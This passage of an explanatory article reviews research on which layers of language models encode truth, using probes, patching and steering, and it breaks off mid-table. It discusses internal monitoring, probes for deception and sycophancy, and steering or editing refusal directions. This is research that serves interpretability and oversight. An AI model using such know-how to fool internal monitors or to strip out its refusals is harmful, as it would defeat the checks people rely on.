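# Do Language Models Represent Truth at Particular Layers? How Stable the Evidence Is

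## What does it mean to say that a layer encodes truth?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, process text in a fixed series of steps, or layers. After each layer the model holds a long list of numbers for every word or word fragment, which anyone with access to the model's internals can copy. Since the early 2020s, researchers have trained simple classifiers, or probes, on these numbers to tell true sentences from false ones or honest answers from deceptive ones. They have often named the layer where this worked, and a statement of that kind is a layer claim. Layer claims matter because anyone who wants to monitor a model from the inside has to choose a layer to read. A layer claim is stable if the same layer would be found again with other sentences, another prompt or another model. Whether it is stable depends first on exactly what the claim means.

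### From text to activations

A model first splits its input into tokens, which can be whole words, punctuation marks or fragments. In an example from Keller and Eisenmann's *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model then looks up a vector for each token and passes the vectors through its layers. Inside a layer, a mechanism called attention brings in information from earlier tokens. In another of their examples, the vector for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier in the text.

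A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes something and adds the result, so that each token carries a running total from the first layer to the last. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, describe the architecture this way and use the standard name for the running total, the residual stream. In symbols, if $h_t^{(\ell)}$ is the activation of token $t$ after layer $\ell$, then

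$$h_t^{(\ell)} = h_t^{(\ell-1)} + f_\ell\left(h_1^{(\ell-1)}, \dots, h_t^{(\ell-1)}\right),$$

where $f_\ell$ stands for everything layer $\ell$ computes from this token and the ones before it. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that turns up in many probing studies, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation.

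Because each layer adds its output to the activations it receives, it is hard to assign truth to a single layer. What a probe can detect after layer 12, it can often still detect after layer 13. The model computes every later activation from earlier ones and its fixed weights, so depth mostly changes how information is represented. A distinction that no simple classifier can find at layer 3 may already be present there in a more complex form, and become easy to detect a few layers later.

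### Probes, scores and layer profiles

Researchers train a probe on sentences labelled true or false, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" and "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". Both come from *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023), which assembled 6,084 statements on six topics. Researchers run each sentence through the model and record the activation of one token, usually the last, at a chosen layer. The last token's activation can reflect the whole sentence, because attention gives each token access only to itself and the tokens before it. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) ends every statement with a full stop so that its probes always read the same token.

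Their probe is a logistic regression, the commonest choice. It subtracts the average activation $\mu^{(\ell)}$ of the training set, multiplies what is left by a vector of weights, and squeezes the result into a probability:

$$p(\text{true}) = \sigma\left(w^{(\ell)} \cdot (h^{(\ell)} - \mu^{(\ell)})\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training adjusts the weights until the probe assigns high probabilities to true statements and low probabilities to false ones. The trained weight vector $w^{(\ell)}$ is the truth direction at layer $\ell$. The further an activation lies along this direction, the higher the probability the probe assigns to the statement being true.

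The mean difference gets by without training. Average the activations of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract:

$$\theta^{(\ell)} = \mu_{\text{true}}^{(\ell)} - \mu_{\text{false}}^{(\ell)}.$$

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, explain why logistic regression and the mean difference can give different directions. If the sentences also vary in a feature unrelated to their truth, and the direction of that feature is not at right angles to the truth direction, logistic regression tilts its weights to avoid the interference, while the mean difference stays the same. The tilt can help logistic regression classify the sentences, but its vector no longer points along the direction the model itself may use.

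Either kind of probe must be tested on statements it was not trained on. One of Marks and Tegmark's datasets has 354 statements, and each activation has 4,096 numbers. With so few statements and so many numbers, some direction will nearly always separate the training statements perfectly, even if their labels are random. The usual test score is AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. With 100 true and 100 false statements, there are 10,000 true-false pairs, and a probe that orders 9,000 of them correctly has an AUROC of 0.9. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value near 0 means the probe ranks almost every pair backwards.

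Accuracy, the other common score, also depends on where the researcher puts the cutoff between "true" and "false". When Azaria and Mitchell tested their last-layer classifier on sentences written by Meta's OPT-6.7b, it labelled 62 per cent correctly with the cutoff at 0.5, and 71 per cent after they used part of the data to find a better cutoff. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, prefer it because no single cutoff is comparable across probes and datasets.

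Repeating this procedure after every layer of a 32-layer model gives 32 probes and 32 scores. The layer profile is the plot of these scores against depth, and the best layer is the one with the highest score. *LUMOS* (2026), a study that traces what models know back to their training data, follows the common practice of testing every layer and keeping the one with the highest AUROC on a held-out development set. This method always selects a layer, whatever the profile looks like. For statements as simple as "The city of Paris is in France", Poulis and colleagues found near-perfect scores from layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When scores are high at almost every layer, which layer scores highest may depend on a handful of test pairs.

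### Four claims in one phrase

"Layer 12 encodes truth" can mean at least four things, and papers slide between them easily.

Saying that layer 12 encodes truth can mean that a probe trained on that layer's activations classifies new statements as true or false more accurately than guessing. Testing layer 12 alone is enough to show this, but the same may hold at thirty other layers. It usually does hold at many of them, because each layer adds its output to a running total that later layers receive.

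Saying that a layer encodes truth can mean that the truth label can be read more accurately from that layer than from the others tested. This depends on which layers were compared and on whether the gap between the best and second-best layers is larger than the noise. Adding a layer to the comparison, or fifty sentences to the test set, can change which layer comes out best without affecting whether the label can be read from layer 12.

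Saying that a layer encodes truth can mean that it is the first layer where a classifier can read the truth label from the model's activations. This is a claim about when the model has done the necessary computation. Which layer comes first depends on the threshold for success, so requiring an AUROC of 0.6 will give an earlier layer than requiring 0.95. It also depends on the classifier, since a more flexible one may succeed at a layer where a linear one fails.

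It can also mean that the model uses the information there, which a probe score cannot establish. A probe shows that a researcher can extract the label, but the model's later layers may not use the direction that the probe found. To test whether they do, researchers change the activations and measure the effect on the output. Marks and Tegmark gave a model the statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and asked it to continue with TRUE or FALSE. They then ran the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, copied a single activation from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, and measured how far the answer moved towards TRUE. Repeating this for each token and layer shows where a swap affects the answer. A weakness of this method, known as patching, is that a swapped activation carries over everything that differs between the two sentences, including which city they name, and not only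 their truth.

In experiments, how well a probe reads truth from a model's activations does not always match how much the model uses the direction the probe found. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements about cities, then pushed LLaMA-2-13B's activations along each probe's direction to see whether the model would treat false Spanish–English translations as true. An effect of 1 would mean that the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones. The mean-difference direction reached 0.77 and the logistic direction 0.13, although the two classified the translations about equally well. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Bajwa and Poesio studied deception, sycophancy and awareness of high stakes, and found that the best layer for steering a behaviour can come well before the best layer for detecting it.

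### Where the layer claims came from

Azaria and Mitchell reasoned that the last layer focuses on predicting the next word and the early layers on low-level features of the text, so they tried the middle layer and four later ones out of 32. Their classifier was a small neural network, and they always tested it on a topic it had not been trained on. For OPT-6.7b, average accuracy was highest at layer 20, at 71 per cent. For Llama-2-7b, it was highest at layer 16, at 83 per cent, and fell steadily from there to the last layer. Since 16 was the earliest layer they tried, the true peak may well lie before it. On 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had written itself, the best layer was 28, a shift they called "somewhat perplexing". The classifier's AUROC there was 0.761, against 0.759 at the last layer. They claimed only to show where a classifier reads truth best, and added that the best layer very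 likely depends on the model.

Li and colleagues probed individual attention heads rather than whole layers. Each layer contains many heads, which work in parallel and each add their own output to the residual stream. The team trained a separate probe on every head of LLaMA-7B, using question-and-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common human misconceptions. Many heads did no better than chance. The best, head 18 in layer 14, reached 83.3 per cent accuracy on held-out pairs, and from the overall pattern the team concluded that "the information is mostly processed in early to middle layers". Probe accuracy shows where truth can be read, not whether the model uses it there, as "processed" suggests. The team then tested use by shifting the outputs of the top-scoring heads, which raised the truthfulness of a related model, Alpaca, from 32.5 to 65.1 per cent on the benchmark.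 That result is evidence for the selected heads as a group, but not for any single layer. Their "layer 14" also refers to something different from what most other papers in this literature measure. A head's output is part of what one layer adds, whereas the residual stream at layer 14 contains everything that the layers up to that point have added.

Marks and Tegmark first used patching to find which activations influence LLaMA-2-13B's output. They found a small group over the end of the statement and its punctuation mark, and used the deepest of these, at layer 15 of 40, for most of their analysis. They also observed that true and false statements separate quickly in the early-middle layers, but later when a statement joins two claims with "and". They add in a footnote that their qualitative results hardly depend on which layer they use, from the early-middle to the late-middle ones. So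 the paper best known for localizing truth makes a fairly loose claim about layers, and doesn't claim that truth is at layer 15 in particular.

In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler argue that probes trained on plain statements fail on statements containing "not" because truth occupies a plane with two directions. One direction tracks truth in general, and the other flips its sign when a sentence is negated. The paper reports the same plane in several models from the Llama and Gemma families. Its claim of universality concerns this geometry, but the analysis used a single layer in each model. In Llama-3-8B this was layer 12, chosen by comparing the distance between true and false activations with the spread within each group. Poulis and colleagues have since argued that the model is in transition at that layer.

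In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied refusal rather than truth. They took the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless requests in 13 chat models, and for each model kept the layer whose direction most strongly affected whether it refused. They count layers from zero and take the activation at the start of a layer, so the same layer number in another paper may refer to a different point in the model.

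| Study | Model | Layer | Relative depth | What singled the layer out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azaria and Mitchell | OPT-6.7b | 20 of 32 | 0.63 | Highest accuracy of five layers |
| Azaria and Mitchell | OPT-6.7b, its own sentences | 28 of 32 | 0.88 | Highest accuracy of five layers |
| Azaria and Mitchell | Llama-2-7b | 16 of 32 | 0.50 | Highest accuracy of five layers |
| Li and colleagues | LLaMA-7B | 14 of 32 | 0.44 | Contains the most accurate attention head |
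| Marks and Tegmark | LLaMA-2-13B | 15 of 40 | 0.38 | Deepest of a group that matters under patching |
| Bürger and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 12 of 32 | 0.38 | Widest separation relative to spread |
| Arditi and colleagues | 13 chat models | varies | 0.26 to 0.78 | Strongest effect on refusal |

Most of the depths for truth fall somewhere around the middle layers. This rough agreement is weaker evidence of a single phenomenon than it seems, because the measurements listed in the last column differ and were made on different models with different sentences.

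### What could have come out differently

Behind every number in that table stand choices and accidents that could have gone another way. To resample is to redraw one of them and repeat the analysis:

- the statements in the test set
- the statements used to train the probe
- the probe's random seed, which sets its starting weights
- the dataset, meaning the topic and form of the sentences
- the prompt around them
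- the training run that produced the model
- the model's size
- the label, that is, what counts as "true" or "deceptive"

Researchers normally assume that a claim about a layer survives the first three. The method in *LUMOS* makes sense only if the layer that performs best on the development set also performs well on later questions. Direct checks of this assumption tend to be partial. Azaria and Mitchell trained each classifier three times, saw very little variation, and inferred that the differences between layers "seem consistent". But retraining on the same statements tests only whether the results depend on the seed, not whether they would hold for another sample of statements.

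Studies just as commonly assume that the right layer stays the same when the dataset or prompt changes, but this assumption is less visible. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), which tests truth probes on altered versions of statements, picks the best layer on the original wording and reuses it for the altered versions. Marks and Tegmark ran their patching experiment with a prompt that asked for a verdict of TRUE or FALSE, then studied activations from the chosen layer without any such prompt. Both are reasonable ways to save work, but they rely on this assumption.

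Almost nobody expects a layer's number to carry over from one model to another, but people do generalize about rough depth, in phrases like "early to middle layers". They rarely mention the training run. A released model such as LLaMA-2-13B comes from a single run, so a claim about that model needs only that run. Claims about language models in general need evidence from more runs, because a second run with the same recipe and a different random initialization might organize its layers differently.

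The label is the easiest thing to change without noticing. Marks and Tegmark use "truth" only for whether a factual statement is correct, and explicitly exclude correct question answering, deception, and compliance with a request to give a wrong answer. Li and colleagues use TruthfulQA to measure whether a model avoids popular misconceptions. In Bajwa and Poesio's training data for deception, both members of a pair contain the same true fact, word for word, and differ only in an earlier instruction to be honest or deceptive, so there is no difference in factual truth for a probe to detect. Papers on where truth is represented cite one another across all three labels, but a layer found for one label is evidence about the others only if the model handles them in the same place.

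## Do different ways of choosing a layer pick the same one?

Researchers choose layers in five main ways. Some take the layer where a probe scores highest on held-out statements, or where the activations for true and false statements are furthest apart relative to their spread. Others swap activations between two runs, or steer them, and take the layer where this changes the output most. The fifth way is to fix a relative depth before looking at any results. The first two methods, which only read activations, tend to give layers that are close together. Swapping and steering can give different layers, because a probe can predict a label almost perfectly at layers where steering has almost no effect.

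### Choosing by how well a probe reads the label

Researchers most often choose the layer whose probe has the highest AUROC on validation data. That score can support the claim that the label is readable at that layer, or that it is most readable there if the gap to the next-best layer exceeds the noise. The scores across layers can also show where the label first becomes readable, if researchers set a threshold beforehand, but they cannot show that the model uses the label.

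The variance ratio needs no probe. It divides the variance between the classes by the variance within them. *Emotion2Skill* (2026), which applies it to emotions in a model's activations, defines both variances as sums over all the dimensions of the activation. For equal numbers of true and false statements, the ratio at layer $\ell$ is

$$R^{(\ell)} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{4}\,\lVert \mu_{\text{true}}^{(\ell)} - \mu_{\text{false}}^{(\ell)} \rVert^2}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(V_{\text{true}}^{(\ell)} + V_{\text{false}}^{(\ell)}\right)},$$

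where $V_{\text{true}}^{(\ell)}$ is the average squared distance of the true statements' activations from their own mean, and $V_{\text{false}}^{(\ell)}$ is the same for the false ones. The numerator is a quarter of the squared length of the mean difference. A layer gets a high ratio when the two class averages lie far apart and each class stays close to its own average.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, adopted this rule because Marks and Tegmark's remark that truth emerges in the early-middle layers did not tell them which layer to probe. For each topic, they combined plain statements, negated statements, and statements joined by "and" or "or", then plotted the ratio at every layer. In Llama-3.1-8B the ratio peaked at layer 12, counted from zero, and in the chat version of the same model they used layer 13. Bürger and colleagues had also used this ratio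 to choose layer 12 in the closely related Llama-3-8B. In Llama-2-7B, however, only the translation topic had a clear peak, but the team still needed a layer and used 12. Even a nearly flat curve has a highest point, and Poulis and colleagues found that the peak moves with the task.

Bao and colleagues also checked that their probes were not creating the result. They gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights and trained four kinds of probe on its layer-12 activations for statements about animals. The probes' AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for all four with the real weights. So the model's training made the truth label readable at layer 12. Because the check covered only that layer, it does not show whether layer 12 is better than the layers near it.

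The ratio and the AUROC can disagree. Suppose each activation has only two numbers. The first averages 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, with a standard deviation of 0.2 within each class. The second is unrelated to truth. Raising the second number's standard deviation from 1 to 10 lowers the ratio from 0.96 to 0.01. The AUROC barely changes, because a logistic regression can ignore the second number and separate the classes almost perfectly in both cases.

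*Emotion2Skill* proves that a higher variance ratio means better separation only for classes that spread equally in every direction. Real activations can spread very unevenly. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) reports that in Gemma-3-12B, the AUROC for truthfulness was 0.596 along the plain mean difference and 0.968 along a direction that corrects for the spread within each class. A high variance ratio is a good reason to try a layer, but it still takes a probe to show that truth is readable there, let alone most readable.

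### Choosing by what happens when activations change

Activation patching gives evidence that the model uses something at the tokens and layers where swapping an activation changes the answer. But swapping the activation at the end of a statement may have no effect, even at a layer where a probe still reads truth perfectly, if a later token has already collected the information it needs from that position.

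*Line of Sight* (2025) found a cut-off of this kind in a model that takes images as well as text. Setting the activations of all image tokens to zero in an early layer ruined the output, but doing so after layer 12 had almost no effect on the coherence of the text, presumably because the necessary image information had already moved to other tokens. By the same logic, the deepest layer at which patching a group of activations changes the output, such as Marks and Tegmark's layer 15, is where the model stops depending on those tokens. Truth may have been represented at those tokens much earlier. The token from which the model predicts the next word has no such cut-off. Swapping its activation after the last layer always copies the whole prediction, because the model computes the prediction from that one vector.

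Steering offers a more direct rule, which is to push the activations along a direction at each layer and keep the layer where behaviour changes most. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) does this in two stages. The model chooses between an answer that shows a behaviour and one that shows its opposite, and the researchers record the probability $\pi$ of the first, counting only those two. They add the direction at every layer with strength +1 and then −1, and find the layer where the average of $\pi$ differs most between the two. They then take the nine layers centred on that one and try nine strengths at each, from −2 to 2. If $G^{+}(\ell)$ is the largest average rise in $\pi$ at layer $\ell$ under any positive strength, and $G^{-}(\ell)$ the largest fall under any negative one, the chosen layer is

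$$\ell^{*} = \arg\max_{\ell}\left[G^{+}(\ell) + G^{-}(\ell)\right].$$

The best layer for steering can depend on which steering strengths are tested. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, steered emotions in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a 28-layer model for text, sound and images. The best layer was 18 at a strength of 0.08 and 20 at 0.12.

Steering at a layer can have a large effect without having the intended one. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) tried to make image-reading models refuse harmful requests more reliably. Refusals of unsafe images peaked at layer 31 in Gemma3 4B, layer 16 in Qwen3-VL 8B and layer 19 in InternVL 3.5 8B. But steering at layer 10 of the Gemma model made it refuse 96.4 per cent of safe requests too. They therefore scored layers partly on stability, favouring those where refusal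 directions computed from two different sets of text prompts agreed.

A steering result is evidence that pushing activations along a direction at a given layer changes the output. It is weaker evidence that the model itself uses the direction there, because the push can work through a route the model does not normally take. Some newer methods don't assume a single best layer. *TopoSteer* (2026) ranks layers by the geometry of their activations, without testing behaviour, and steers at several of the top-ranked ones. This saves computation, but the ranking alone is not evidence that the model uses the direction at those layers. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) chooses a different set of layers for each input. If this improves steering, a model's "best layer" is best only on average, and individual inputs would do better with other layers.

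The last rule is to fix the depth in advance. Sadeghi and Becker used about 0.44 of the model's depth, which meant layer 14 of 32 in LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B, and layer 21 of 48 in Gemma-3-12B. Because the layer isn't chosen for its score, selection doesn't inflate that score. But the chosen depth may not suit the property. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) tried to steer two small models from London towards Paris. Steering at the middle layer, a common default, had no effect in either model, but steering at layer 22 of 26 made Gemma-2-2B complete "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France".

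Wang and colleagues propose a better default because the best steering layer in each of their three models was between 48% and 74% of the way through the model. This is weak evidence, since three layers chosen at random would fall within a band that narrow about one time in six.

| Rule | What researchers measure | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Highest validation AUROC | How well a probe ranks new statements | The label is readable here; it is most readable here if the gap exceeds the noise |
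| Highest variance ratio | Distance between class means relative to spread | The label is readable here, once a probe confirms it |
| Activation patching | How far a swapped activation moves the answer | The model uses something at this token and layer |
| Steering effect | How far a push moves behaviour | The output responds to this direction here |
| Fixed relative depth | Nothing, until they test the layer | None by itself |

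None of the five rules picks out the first layer where truth becomes readable. That claim needs the threshold described above.

### Truth reads well at many layers and steers at few

In their paper's appendix, Sadeghi and Becker repeated both reading and steering at ten depths in the same three models, which allows a direct comparison of the two. At each depth they computed the mean difference and pushed the activations along it. The push was a tenth as long as the activation, or a hundredth in Gemma, whose activations are much larger.

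They measured truthfulness on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. For each question, they subtracted the log-probability of the most likely incorrect answer from that of the correct answer. The steering effect is the change in this margin. For sentiment, they gave the model the first 24 words of a Yelp review followed by "Overall, the experience was". The effect is the change in the log-odds that the next word comes from a list of eight positive words, such as "great", rather than a list of eight negative ones, such as "terrible".

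| Relative depth | Layer (LLaMA and Qwen / Gemma) | LLaMA, truth | LLaMA, sentiment | Qwen, truth | Qwen, sentiment | Gemma, truth | Gemma, sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 4 / 6 | −0.016 | 0.071 | 0.063 | 0.040 | 0.014 | 0.002 |
| 0.25 | 8 / 12 | 0.309 | 0.228 | 0.196 | 0.229 | 0.125 | 0.086 |
| 0.31 | 10 / 15 | 0.455 | 0.300 | 0.269 | 0.364 | 0.246 | 0.253 |
| 0.38 | 12 / 18 | 0.427 | 0.457 | 0.308 | 0.460 | 0.368 | 0.515 |
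| 0.44 | 14 / 21 | 0.333 | 0.849 | 0.600 | 0.589 | 0.561 | 0.732 |
| 0.50 | 16 / 24 | 0.194 | 1.109 | 0.562 | 0.668 | 0.381 | 0.967 |
| 0.56 | 18 / 27 | 0.117 | 1.065 | 0.289 | 1.050 | 0.046 | 0.931 |
| 0.63 | 20 / 30 | 0.065 | 1.097 | 0.121 | 1.041 | 0.047 | 0.772 |
| 0.75 | 24 / 36 | 0.041 | 0.974 | 0.096 | 1.266 | 0.030 | 0.627 |
| 0.88 | 28 / 42 | 0.011 | 1.135 | 0.136 | 1.359 | 0.033 | 0.564 |

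For truthfulness in LLaMA, the effect of steering is 0.455 at layer 10, 0.333 at layer 14, 0.065 at layer 20 and 0.011 at layer 28. These are differences of logarithms, so 0.455 means that steering typically multiplied the correct answer's probability, relative to that of its most likely alternative, by about 1.6. At layer 28 the factor is 1.01. The best probe's AUROC stays between 0.937 and 0.960 from layer 10 to layer 28. Someone choosing a layer by AUROC would therefore lose very little by picking layer 28, but would conclude from steering truthfulness there that the model hardly responds to truth.

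The drop is just as steep in the other two models. In Gemma the effect falls from 0.561 at layer 21 to 0.046 at layer 27. In all three models, AUROC for truthfulness peaks near the layer where steering is strongest, at layers 14, 16 and 24 compared with 10, 14 and 21 for steering. The two rules therefore pick similar layers, but they differ in how much the choice matters.

For sentiment, by contrast, the steering effect in LLaMA rises until layer 16 and then stays level, while in Qwen it is still rising at layer 28, ten layers after the AUROC peak. Steering Qwen at the layer where the sentiment probe works best would therefore lose about a fifth of the available effect.

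The mean difference may be a bad direction in the later layers, so Sadeghi and Becker looked for better ones between it and a direction that corrects for spread. They chose the best of these on half of the held-out questions and tested it on the other half. In Qwen, this raised the effect on truthfulness at layer 20 from 0.125 to 0.302, still less than half of the 0.647 that the same procedure gives at layer 14. In LLaMA, it raised the effect at layer 28 from 0.028 to 0.053, compared with 0.413 at layer 10. A poor direction explains part of the decline in later layers in Qwen and almost none of it in LLaMA.

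### What a late change can still do

Reading stays good because the running total carries information forward, so a probe at layer 28 can still use what the model worked out at layer 12. Steering depends on what happens afterwards. A push at layer 28 of LLaMA, counting from zero, has only three more layers to act through before the model picks a word. If it takes several layers to turn "this is true" into a preference for the correct answer, the push arrives too late. Wang and colleagues put this idea into a formula. With $p(\ell)$ for the probe's accuracy at layer $\ell$ and $L$ for the last layer, they suppose that

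$$\text{steering effect at } \ell \;\propto\; \max(0,\, p(\ell) - a)\,\times\,\max(0,\, L - \ell - b),$$

where $a$ is a minimum accuracy and $b$ a minimum number of remaining layers. They fitted both numbers separately for each model. The formula gave the right steering peak for Qwen2.5-Omni, layer 20, and missed by one layer for Phi-4-Multimodal, at 16 instead of 15. For MiniCPM-o-4.5 it predicted layer 10, and the measured peak was layer 19. Two adjustable numbers can easily hit a single peak, so the two successes prove little.

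The sentiment results contradict the formula more clearly. In LLaMA, 17 layers follow layer 14 and 3 follow layer 28, and the probe is slightly better at layer 14. If the formula held for sentiment, steering would work more than five times as well at layer 14 as at layer 28. But the measured effect was larger at layer 28 (1.135) than at layer 14 (0.849), so having few layers left can't by itself make steering fail.

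Late pushes still affect the model's predictions. Sadeghi and Becker also measured how much each push changed predictions on unrelated Wikipedia sentences, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For the truthfulness direction in LLaMA, it was 0.0004 at layer 4 and 0.0062 at layer 28. The late push disturbed the model about fifteen times as much and still left truthfulness almost unchanged. The table therefore compares layers at different levels of disturbance. A smaller push at layer 28, chosen to match the disturbance at layer 4, would presumably affect truthfulness even less. If the disturbance also grew with depth for sentiment, some of the strong late effects there come from a more disruptive push.

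A better explanation is that steering truthfulness requires more processing by later layers than steering sentiment does. Sentiment was measured with two short lists of words, so a late direction that already points towards "great" and away from "terrible" needs no more processing. Correct answers to TruthfulQA questions use different words each time, so no fixed direction can favour all of them, and some later layer has to combine the direction with the question. This is an inference from how the two effects were scored. The sweep cannot confirm it, because the property and the type of measurement changed together. Repeating the sweep with truthfulness measured by the words TRUE and FALSE would help to separate the two.

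Billa's experiments support the part about words. They use the logit lens, a technique that applies the model's final step, the one that turns a vector into scores for possible next words, to the activations of an earlier layer. If $C$ stands for that step and a researcher adds a direction $d$ to an activation $h$, then roughly

$$C(h + d) \approx C(h) + C(d).$$

The push raises a word's score if $C(d)$ gives that word a high value. In Gemma-2-2B, a trained probe classified the answers with more than 93 per cent accuracy at every layer, but steering in the early layers did nothing. Steering at the layer where the logit lens most often gave the right answer achieved at least 99.7 per cent of the best possible effect for four of five kinds of task, such as simple arithmetic and word opposites, but only 0.1 per cent for the fifth, geography. Logit-lens accuracy and steering effect both rise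 with depth, which alone could make them correlate, but a moderate correlation (0.51) remains after controlling for depth. As in the sentiment test, these tasks all have one-word answers, each push aimed at one fixed word, such as "Spanish", and steering works best near the end of the model.

Steering can also fail at an early layer, because the many layers after it can erase the change. *Stories in Space* (2026) chose layer 9 because probes for all its subjects were close to their best there, but steering at that layer alone did not change the model's behaviour. Probes at later layers detected the change at first, but it was gone a few layers on. Steering at a whole range of layers made the change last to the output.

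Wang and colleagues report the largest gap between reading and steering, a factor of 26, but most of it comes from comparing steering at four layers with steering at one. Steering Qwen2.5-Omni towards joy at four middle layers together raised the average probability of joy in its text by 0.55, while steering at layer 27 alone, where their probe worked best, raised it by 0.02. Steering at layer 18 alone raised it by 0.15, about seven times the effect at layer 27, though the confidence interval just includes zero. In their separate sweep of single layers, the effect for joy also peaked at layer 18, so the gap seems real but much smaller than a factor of 26.

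### How steady the choice is for refusal

In *COSMIC*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) tested how stable layer selection is for refusal. Like Arditi and colleagues, they start with mean differences in activations between harmful and harmless requests. They compute one difference at every layer for each of the last five tokens before the reply, which gives 160 candidates in a 32-layer model. They then apply each candidate and score how closely the activations for one kind of request come to resemble those for the other. This score uses only activations, whereas Arditi and colleagues scored candidates by signs of refusal in the model's output.

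Both procedures discard candidates from the last fifth of the layers before choosing, so neither can select a refusal layer deeper than about 0.8 of the way through the model, even if the strongest effect is deeper. The deepest one that Arditi and colleagues found, at 0.78, is just under that limit.

Siu and colleagues altered the selection data by adding an instruction to refuse everything, so that the model's replies no longer distinguished harmful from harmless requests. They did this for six models and two ways of applying the direction, a linear one and an "affine" one that also corrects for a baseline. When only the validation prompts included the instruction, the method chose the same layer and token position in 10 of 12 cases, and in one of the other two only the token position changed.

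That is a demanding change to the prompts, but it did not change the candidate directions. When the training prompts also included the instruction, which changed the mean differences themselves, the method selected the same layer and token in only 1 of 12 cases. The median shift was four layers, and three of the twelve cases shifted by eight or more. In these tests, the selection was stable only when the candidate directions stayed the same. Neither test drew a new sample of requests.

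With linear editing, the choice of scoring rule made little difference. The output-based and activation-based rules agreed to within one layer in all seven models where both selected a layer. With the activation-based rule, switching from linear to affine editing changed the selected layer in all eight models tested, by between 1 and 21 layers. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the selection moved from layer 10 to layer 14.

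A method can consistently pick a layer that works poorly. In Gemma-2-27B with linear editing, the method picked layer 0 with both the original and the altered validation prompts. Adding the direction from that layer was meant to make the model refuse all harmless requests, but the model refused only 3 per cent of them.

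## When is one layer really better than another?

On TruthfulQA, Sadeghi and Becker measured an AUROC of 0.960 at layer 14 of LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.959 at layer 16. Layer 14 scored highest, but a handful of different test questions might have put layer 16 ahead. A gap between two layers is evidence of a real difference only if it is larger than the gaps chance produces, and picking the best of many layers makes large chance gaps more likely.

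### How precisely a test set measures AUROC

A probe's AUROC on a test set is an estimate of the AUROC it would have on an unlimited supply of similar examples. The standard error is the typical distance between the two. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, gave a formula that needs only the AUROC, $A$, and the number of examples in each class. For $n_T$ true and $n_F$ false answers it is

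$$\mathrm{SE}(A) = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_T-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_F-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_T\, n_F}}, \qquad Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \quad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}.$$

$Q_1$ approximates the chance that two random true answers both score higher than one random false answer. $Q_2$ approximates the chance that one random true answer scores higher than two random false ones. The formula needs them because the true-false pairs share answers. One false answer with an unusually high score puts hundreds of pairs in the wrong order, so the pairs provide much less information than the same number of independent pairs would.

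Sadeghi and Becker tested truthfulness on 1,291 true and 1,647 false answers. At an AUROC of 0.96, $A^2$ is 0.9216, $Q_1$ is 0.9231 and $Q_2$ is 0.9404. The three terms in the numerator are 0.04, 1.91 and 30.96, and the denominator is 2,126,277. The standard error is the square root of the fraction, 0.0039. It would be 0.0001 if all 2.1 million pairs were independent. The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the AUROC, from 0.952 to 0.968.

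With 50 true and 50 false answers, the same AUROC has a standard error of 0.020, and the interval runs from 0.92 to 1.00. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes about four times as many answers. The formula treats the trained probe as fixed, so it accounts for chance variation in the test sample but not for variation from retraining the probe on other examples.

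### A flat stretch over more than half the network

In the sweep that showed how steering fades with depth, Sadeghi and Becker also measured AUROC at the same ten depths in the same three models. Besides truthfulness and sentiment, they tested a third label, "unknown". Each model answered 4,000 factual questions from the PopQA dataset six times, and a question was labeled "unknown" if none of the six answers was correct. The probe reads the last token of the prompt, before the model answers. At every layer, they tried several directions between the mean difference and one that corrects for spread, and reported the best.

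| Relative depth | Layer (LLaMA and Qwen / Gemma) | LLaMA, truth | LLaMA, sentiment | LLaMA, unknown | Qwen, truth | Qwen, sentiment | Qwen, unknown | Gemma, truth | Gemma, sentiment | Gemma, unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 4 / 6 | 0.886 | 0.915 | 0.782 | 0.874 | 0.880 | 0.764 | 0.821 | 0.831 | 0.650 |
| 0.25 | 8 / 12 | 0.931 | 0.957 | 0.888 | 0.916 | 0.920 | 0.918 | 0.894 | 0.922 | 0.885 |
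| 0.31 | 10 / 15 | 0.946 | 0.971 | 0.902 | 0.932 | 0.943 | 0.935 | 0.927 | 0.957 | 0.859 |
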